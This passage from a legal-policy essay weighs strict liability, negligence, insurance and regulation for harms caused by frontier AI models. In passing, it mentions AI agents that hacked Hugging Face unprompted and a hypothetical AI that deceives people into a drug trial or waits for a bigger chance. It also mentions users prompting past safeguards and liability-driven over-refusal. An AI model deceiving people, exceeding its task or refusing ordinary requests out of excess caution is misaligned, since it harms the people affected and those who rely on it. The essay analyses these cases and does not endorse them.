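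The exclusion would not bar a claim by Hugging Face, which never sought out OpenAI's agents. Someone with a chatbot subscription could still sue over an attack by a stranger's agent. A court could decide either way if a hospital used an AI diagnostician without telling the patient, because the patient sought the benefit of treatment but never chose to deal with an AI system.

The exclusion seems fair for animals because zoo visitors know they are going to see tigers. Few users of an AI agent can judge its risks so easily. A statute can protect them, and the Future of Life Institute's bill appears to do so, since it lets "any person suffering catastrophic harm" sue and overrides contrary terms of service. But it also declares frontier development abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law", and a developer could argue that this wording brings in the common-law exclusion. One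 more sentence in the bill could rule this out.

### Orders from strangers

Unlike a tiger, a model takes instructions from millions of strangers, some of whom mean harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a model so good at teaching programming that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal the money, and another that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malicious software to many more computers. If developers were strictly liable for all misuse, they would have to pay in both cases, even though the same abilities make the models useful to honest people. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would reject that result.

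The underlying economic argument is that a strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its model causes but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a programming lesson is worth $1 in total to the learner and the people who later use the learner's software. The developer earns 10 cents from it, and the average lesson causes 20 cents of harm because a few learners become hackers. Society gains 80 cents from each lesson, but a developer that has to pay for the harm loses 10 cents, so it offers fewer lessons or none. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing as long as offering the lessons is reasonable.

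The developer could raise its price, which would reduce the problem wherever customers will pay. But it can't charge everyone who benefits from the learner's work, and it would still have a reason to refuse particular requests. Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe doses of a common medicine. A developer that had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm would train its model to refuse far too often.

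One reply, which an English judge gave in 1880 in a case about a dangerous machine, is that an activity that can't pay for its own damage should stop. Ramakrishnan answers that liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market. Weil replies that governments should subsidise AI development that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy leaves the developer with the same reason to refuse a risky request, because refusing still avoids the damages. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and no legislature is likely to create one that precise. This is a strong objection to making developers strictly liable for ordinary misuse.

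Weil and Henson could instead limit strict liability to a model's abnormally dangerous capabilities, which would include designing a new pathogen but not sending email. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw the line clearly. An agent that can attack a power grid by itself seems to be on the dangerous side, but it is less clear where to put a model that finds flaws in complicated software, or one that finds them in simple software. The same skill helps defenders repair the flaws. Ramakrishnan argues that any sensible line would depend on weighing risks against reasons for release, which negligence law already does more openly.

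The Future of Life Institute's bill mostly avoids sorting skills because liability depends on the size of the harm, but it only partly avoids the misuse problem. If the programming student shut down a power grid, the developer would be strictly liable if a court found that the model had caused the disruption, even if the lessons were useful to everybody else.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because judges can adjust it, either by ruling that a developer owes no duty in a whole category of cases or by dismissing a weak claim before it reaches a jury. Negligence also gives victims' lawyers a reason to investigate how a company managed its risks, and the publicity may deter the company more than the damages do. But these advantages depend on courts being able to tell what a careful company would have done. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes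 a bill that could help, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish standards and best practices for securing AI agents.

Ramakrishnan's objection is much weaker when a model does something harmful that nobody asked for. He concedes that a carefully drafted rule of strict liability for clear malfunctions would avoid most of his criticisms, because such a malfunction is strong evidence of carelessness. He would still apply negligence law to these cases and let the jury infer fault. But his concession covers much of what alarmed people in 2026. OpenAI had not asked its agents to rob Hugging Face, and society loses little if developers become more reluctant to run agents that might do that.

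Separating misuse from malfunction would therefore answer most of the objection about strangers. The hardest cases are those where a user gets around a model's safeguards through prompting, because the user meant harm and the safeguards also failed.

### Settling up among the defendants

Advocates of strict liability can also reply that the victim need not identify a single keeper. Suppose a court finds a developer, a deployer and a user all liable for a $10 million loss, with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $10 million from the developer, who then claims $3 million from the deployer and $1 million from the user. If the user is bankrupt, the other defendants bear the user's $1 million share instead of the victim.

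Joint liability spares the victim a dispute over each party's share, but a court still has to decide who is liable. It would not make the university's developer a keeper if the developer wasn't one already. It can also leave a rich company paying for a poor one's mistakes. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), based on product liability, carries that risk too, because it allows courts to hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable. It treats the developer as the model's manufacturer unless a third party has altered the model substantially and unforeseeably.

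The AI LEAD Act, a federal proposal from 2025, would place liability first on the developer. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that deployers may be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but can ask a court to drop them from the case if the developer is available and solvent.

The simplest answer is to make the developer alone strictly liable, much as nuclear law does with a plant's operator. The victim then knows whom to sue, and the company best able to test and change the model pays. The Future of Life Institute adds that developers now use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can do little to test or fix the model. For this reason, the Institute's catastrophic-harm bill exempts everyone downstream of the developer.

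Exempting deployers gives them less reason to be careful. Suppose the university's mistakes killed 100 patients within a year, enough to count as catastrophic harm under the bill. The university would be exempt, and the developer might owe everything unless it could show that its part was not a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm for the law to hold it responsible. Patients could still sue the university for negligence, but they would have little need to. The Future of Life Institute's text gives a developer that has paid damages a right to contribution only from other developers, so it would have to rely on the state's general law to recover anything from the university.

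Kahn warns that strict liability might also push AI companies to enter their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for a deployer's mistakes may decide that running the service itself is safer. It could instead vet its customers or charge more for risky uses, but the model bill would bar contracts that make customers cover the developer's liability. That protects small firms from unfair terms but gives developers another reason to compete with them.

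### Three ways to divide the bill

In October 2026 two proposals in Congress divided responsibility differently from the institute's bill. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which covers hacking by AI agents. Representative Lori Trahan released what Targeted News Service calls a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act.

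| Proposal | Who may have to pay | Does the victim have to prove fault? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Frontier developers | No, but the harm must be catastrophic | Published for state legislatures in July 2026 |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Developers and users | Yes | Reported as introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| Trahan's CLAIM Act | Developers | No | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |

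Roll Call reported that Hawley and Murphy's bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill comes closest to treating developer and user as separate keepers, each answerable for their own conduct. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, adds that it covers both criminal and civil liability. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk, which is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. Stanciuc instead describes the developer's duty as putting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which sounds closer to negligence. On either account, liability is not strict, because the victim has to show that somebody behaved badly.

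Stanciuc reports that Trahan's draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which is strict liability. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. If the final text protects only third parties, its scope will be nearly the same as section 24's, and users will have to rely on other claims.

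The outcome of the spoiled food case depends on which bill applies. The shipping firm would get nothing under the institute's bill, because $2 million is far below the threshold for catastrophic property damage. Under Hawley and Murphy's bill, the firm would have to prove fault, and a customer who only asked for freight prices was hardly reckless. Under Trahan's draft, as Stanciuc describes it, the developer would have to pay even if it had been careful.

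## What if the harm is larger than anyone can pay?

A tiger can injure only a limited number of people before someone stops it. Its keeper can usually pay for the injuries or insure against them, and in Great Britain the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976 requires most private keepers to hold a council licence and liability insurance. Strict liability influences keepers' decisions because they expect to pay for all the harm. But a frontier model might cause losses that no company could pay. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay what a court would award "judgment-proof". Liability doesn't fully deter such a defendant, because it would pay only part of the award.

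### A trillion-dollar loss and a $50 billion company

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a developer's models will cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%. The expected loss would fall from $10 billion a year to $5 billion. But if the developer can pay at most $50 billion, its expected liability would fall only from $500 million a year to $250 million. If it cared only about liability, it would spend no more than $250 million a year on a precaution worth 20 times as much to society.

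The incentive disappears when a precaution limits the size of a catastrophe without making it less likely. Halving the damage to $500 billion would also save society $5 billion a year but save the developer nothing, because either catastrophe would bankrupt it.

Strict liability still works as intended for harms below $50 billion. The Future of Life Institute's model bill applies once property damage reaches $1 billion, an amount this developer could easily pay. The objection therefore concerns only the worst harms the bill covers.

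For some of those harms, nobody would collect damages. Weil points out that no one could sue over human extinction, and that a lesser catastrophe might still leave the courts unable to function. The developer's expected liability would then be zero with or without the precaution. These outcomes are remote from ordinary tort law, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic has told prospective investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The people who run AI companies have obvious personal reasons to avoid killing everyone, but liability does not add to them.

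### Would negligence do better?

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a developer can't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, while the other carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage and earns more money. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either catastrophe, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had taken reasonable care, in which case it would owe nothing. Even a modest improvement in its odds of surviving would give the developer a strong reason to choose the safer release.

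Ramakrishnan also argues that, under negligence, a company's general counsel can tell its leaders that good testing and safeguards offer some protection against bankruptcy. Under strict liability, counsel can't make that argument, which leaves more decisions to businesspeople and programmers, who may be less sensitive to the risks. For these reasons Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability even for catastrophic malfunctions, although most of his other objections do not apply to malfunctions.

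But the developer's ability to pay also limits its incentive to take precautions under negligence, though the limit is higher. In the $50 billion example, suppose a jury would certainly excuse a developer that had taken the precaution. Taking it would then save the developer its whole expected liability of $500 million, twice as much as under strict liability. If the precaution cost $1 billion, a self-interested developer would still not take it.

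A second set of figures from Ramakrishnan leads to the same conclusion. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a possible $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those numbers.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected liability under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
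| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive regime is clearly best for society. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic one, which costs it $60 million including expected liability. If juries reliably treated the advanced regime as reasonable care, negligence would do better, because the developer could spend $50 million and owe nothing. But if juries insisted on the comprehensive regime, the developer would choose the basic one and risk a ruinous judgment. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime too, but on these figures the incentive is far too small to cover the extra cost.

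Negligence therefore has an advantage over strict liability for the largest harms, if a jury would excuse a careful company after a $200 billion disaster. But neither rule makes the company take every precaution that is worth taking.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance can let a company pay for more harm than its own assets would cover, but in 2026 insurers offered AI developers little of it. On 26 October, Anthropic filed a registration statement (S-1) as a step towards selling shares to the public, and warned in it that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). Anthropic also warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns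 Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Companies list every possible risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence, but the known figures support it. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance, though Semafor notes that accounts of the amount differ. That sum would pay for 0.03% of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

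Businesses that use AI may soon have less cover too. Most corporate policies predate the spread of generative AI and generally still apply to it. But more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of such requests. A few specialist insurers offer AI cover, but CSIS puts their limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. A deployer that loses its cover will be less able to pay its share of a joint judgment, which leaves the developer to pay more of it.

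The insurers have understandable reasons for holding back. They have no reliable record of losses for calculating premiums, as EconoFact explains, and they fear the costs could be extremely high. They also cannot see which models a customer uses or whether the customer's safeguards work. A fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas a fire insurer can rely on most of the houses it covers not burning on the same night.

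### Making small incidents pay for large ones

Weil would make companies pay in advance for catastrophes too large to compensate afterward. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. In Weil's example, an AI system struggles to recruit volunteers for a risky drug trial, so it manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The company can compensate them, but the case also shows that the system deceives people to finish a task, and a more cunning system might have waited for a bigger opportunity.

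In the $50 billion example, the expected loss is $10 billion a year and the developer's expected liability is $500 million, which leaves $9.5 billion that no judgment would cover. Suppose the same danger also has a 20% chance each year of causing a smaller incident that the developer can pay for. To make up the difference, the award in that incident would have to be $9.5 billion divided by 0.2, or $47.5 billion.

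In theory, this solves the problem. If the precaution halves the chance of both a warning incident and the catastrophe, the developer saves $4.75 billion a year in expected punitive damages and $250 million in ordinary liability. The total, $5 billion, equals society's gain from the precaution.

But the award takes almost everything the developer has, leaving only $2.5 billion to compensate the people hurt in the warning incident. If the company kept operating, it would have much less to lose from a later catastrophe. If the yearly chance of a warning incident were 10% instead, the award would have to be $95 billion, which the developer could not pay. Weil acknowledges this limit. With 1,000 warning incidents for each catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only ten they probably cannot deter the most extreme risks. The example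 has 20 warning incidents per catastrophe, which is barely enough.

The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If it put the yearly risk at 0.1% when it was really 1%, it would award $4.75 billion, a tenth of the right amount. A company might also train its model to avoid the small deceptions that serve as warnings and lead to lawsuits, but leave it just as likely to do something terrible later. That would save the company money and make the method less effective, since there would be fewer cases in which to collect damages.

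American law is another obstacle to Weil's proposal. Weil wants punitive damages to cover risks that remain even when a developer follows best practice, but the Restatement (Second) reserves them for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's rights. A legislature could change that rule, but not the constitutional limit in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), where the Supreme Court said that punitive awards of far more than nine times the victim's compensation would rarely be lawful. For the $2 million of spoiled food in the earlier example, that suggests a ceiling of around $18 million in punitive damages.

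A weaker version of the proposal may still be worth having. A $5 billion award after a serious warning incident would be far below the theoretical figure, but it would raise the value of the precaution to the developer from $250 million to $750 million a year. The award would be within nine times the compensation only if the victims lost more than about $550 million.

### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear power faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when a reactor accident might have cost more than any electricity company could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability and required plants to carry insurance. In 2024, each plant site had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more, the operators of all large US reactors would share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and these contributions made roughly $16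 billion available.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a version for frontier AI. The developer would be strictly liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have caused them. It would also be exclusively liable, so victims could not sue anyone else, and its liability would have a cap. Every developer would have to buy insurance. (Trout has since joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the AI insurance business.)

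Compulsory insurance is especially attractive when companies are racing each other. Trout suggests that the developers who most underestimate the danger may be the most successful, because they move fastest. Compulsory insurance would turn a remote and uncertain loss into a premium due this year, which even an overconfident company would have to pay.

Trout argues that a cap set well above the developer's assets, with insurance behind it, would improve on the present position even if it looks like a gift to the industry, because bankruptcy already caps what a company pays. In the running example, suppose the cap is $200 billion and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. The premium would be $2 billion a year, or $1 billion if the insurer could verify that the developer had taken the precaution. That $1 billion annual saving is four times what the developer would gain from the precaution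 under strict liability alone. After a catastrophe, victims would receive $200 billion instead of $50 billion.

They would still be $800 billion short, and the developer would still ignore $4 billion of the precaution's $5 billion value. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, not to prevent catastrophes. Trout answers that a cap much above $200 billion probably would not make developers more careful and would only reduce how much AI development they do. But reducing a dangerous activity is one of the traditional purposes of strict liability. A cap can also be too low. Copying the nuclear industry's $16 billion figure would weaken deterrence, because this developer could pay more than that from its own assets.

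Trout also expects insurers to act as private regulators, and nuclear power offers some evidence for this. The industry's liability insurer sends engineers to inspect plants. Another nuclear insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. When one company ignored the Institute's warnings, the Institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the chief executive's removal. But these insurers worked alongside a powerful public regulator, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed to the industry's safety record.

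The larger difficulty is getting insurers to provide $200 billion of cover when OpenAI has reportedly managed to buy about $300 million. If nobody sells the required cover, compulsory insurance amounts to a ban. CSIS proposes a federal backstop modelled on Price-Anderson for catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot absorb, and Trout also expects government to deal with the uninsurable risks. A backstop could make the scheme workable, but only if the government charged developers according to how dangerous their models are, since otherwise taxpayers would be subsidising the risk.

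### Rules that apply before the harm

Even with tigers, the law uses licences and bans on private ownership as well as damages. These restrictions don't depend on how much the keeper could pay after an attack.

The same is true of AI. If the precaution in the example cost $2 billion a year, the developer would refuse it under strict liability, under negligence and under Trout's $200 billion cap. A regulator could require it, and society would gain $3 billion a year after paying for the precaution. The regulator's threat would also be credible, because a company that cannot pay $1 trillion still suffers badly if it loses permission to train or release its next model.

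Weil doubts that regulators know what to require. Engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe, and developers understand their models better than officials do. Weil thinks no rules could ensure safety except a ban on models above some level of capability. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, which would soon be out of date, but a weaker one against the outside checks on developers' own safety work that Ramakrishnan calls for. Weil's own method requires a court to estimate the chance of catastrophe after a warning incident. A regulator would need a similar estimate, but could order tests to improve it while there was still time to act.

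Weil accepts that regulators may have to approve models, as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, if warning incidents turn out to be rare. Approval before release would not be enough, because the break-ins at Hugging Face and other organisations happened during tests. The rules would also have to cover what developers do with models internally. The safety protocols that California and New York require offer limited protection if nobody outside the company checks whether they work.

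Regulators will also miss things, especially in a field that changes this quickly. A company that knows more than its regulator needs a reason to act on what it knows, and liability gives it one for any harm the company can pay for, as long as following the regulator's rules is not a complete defence.
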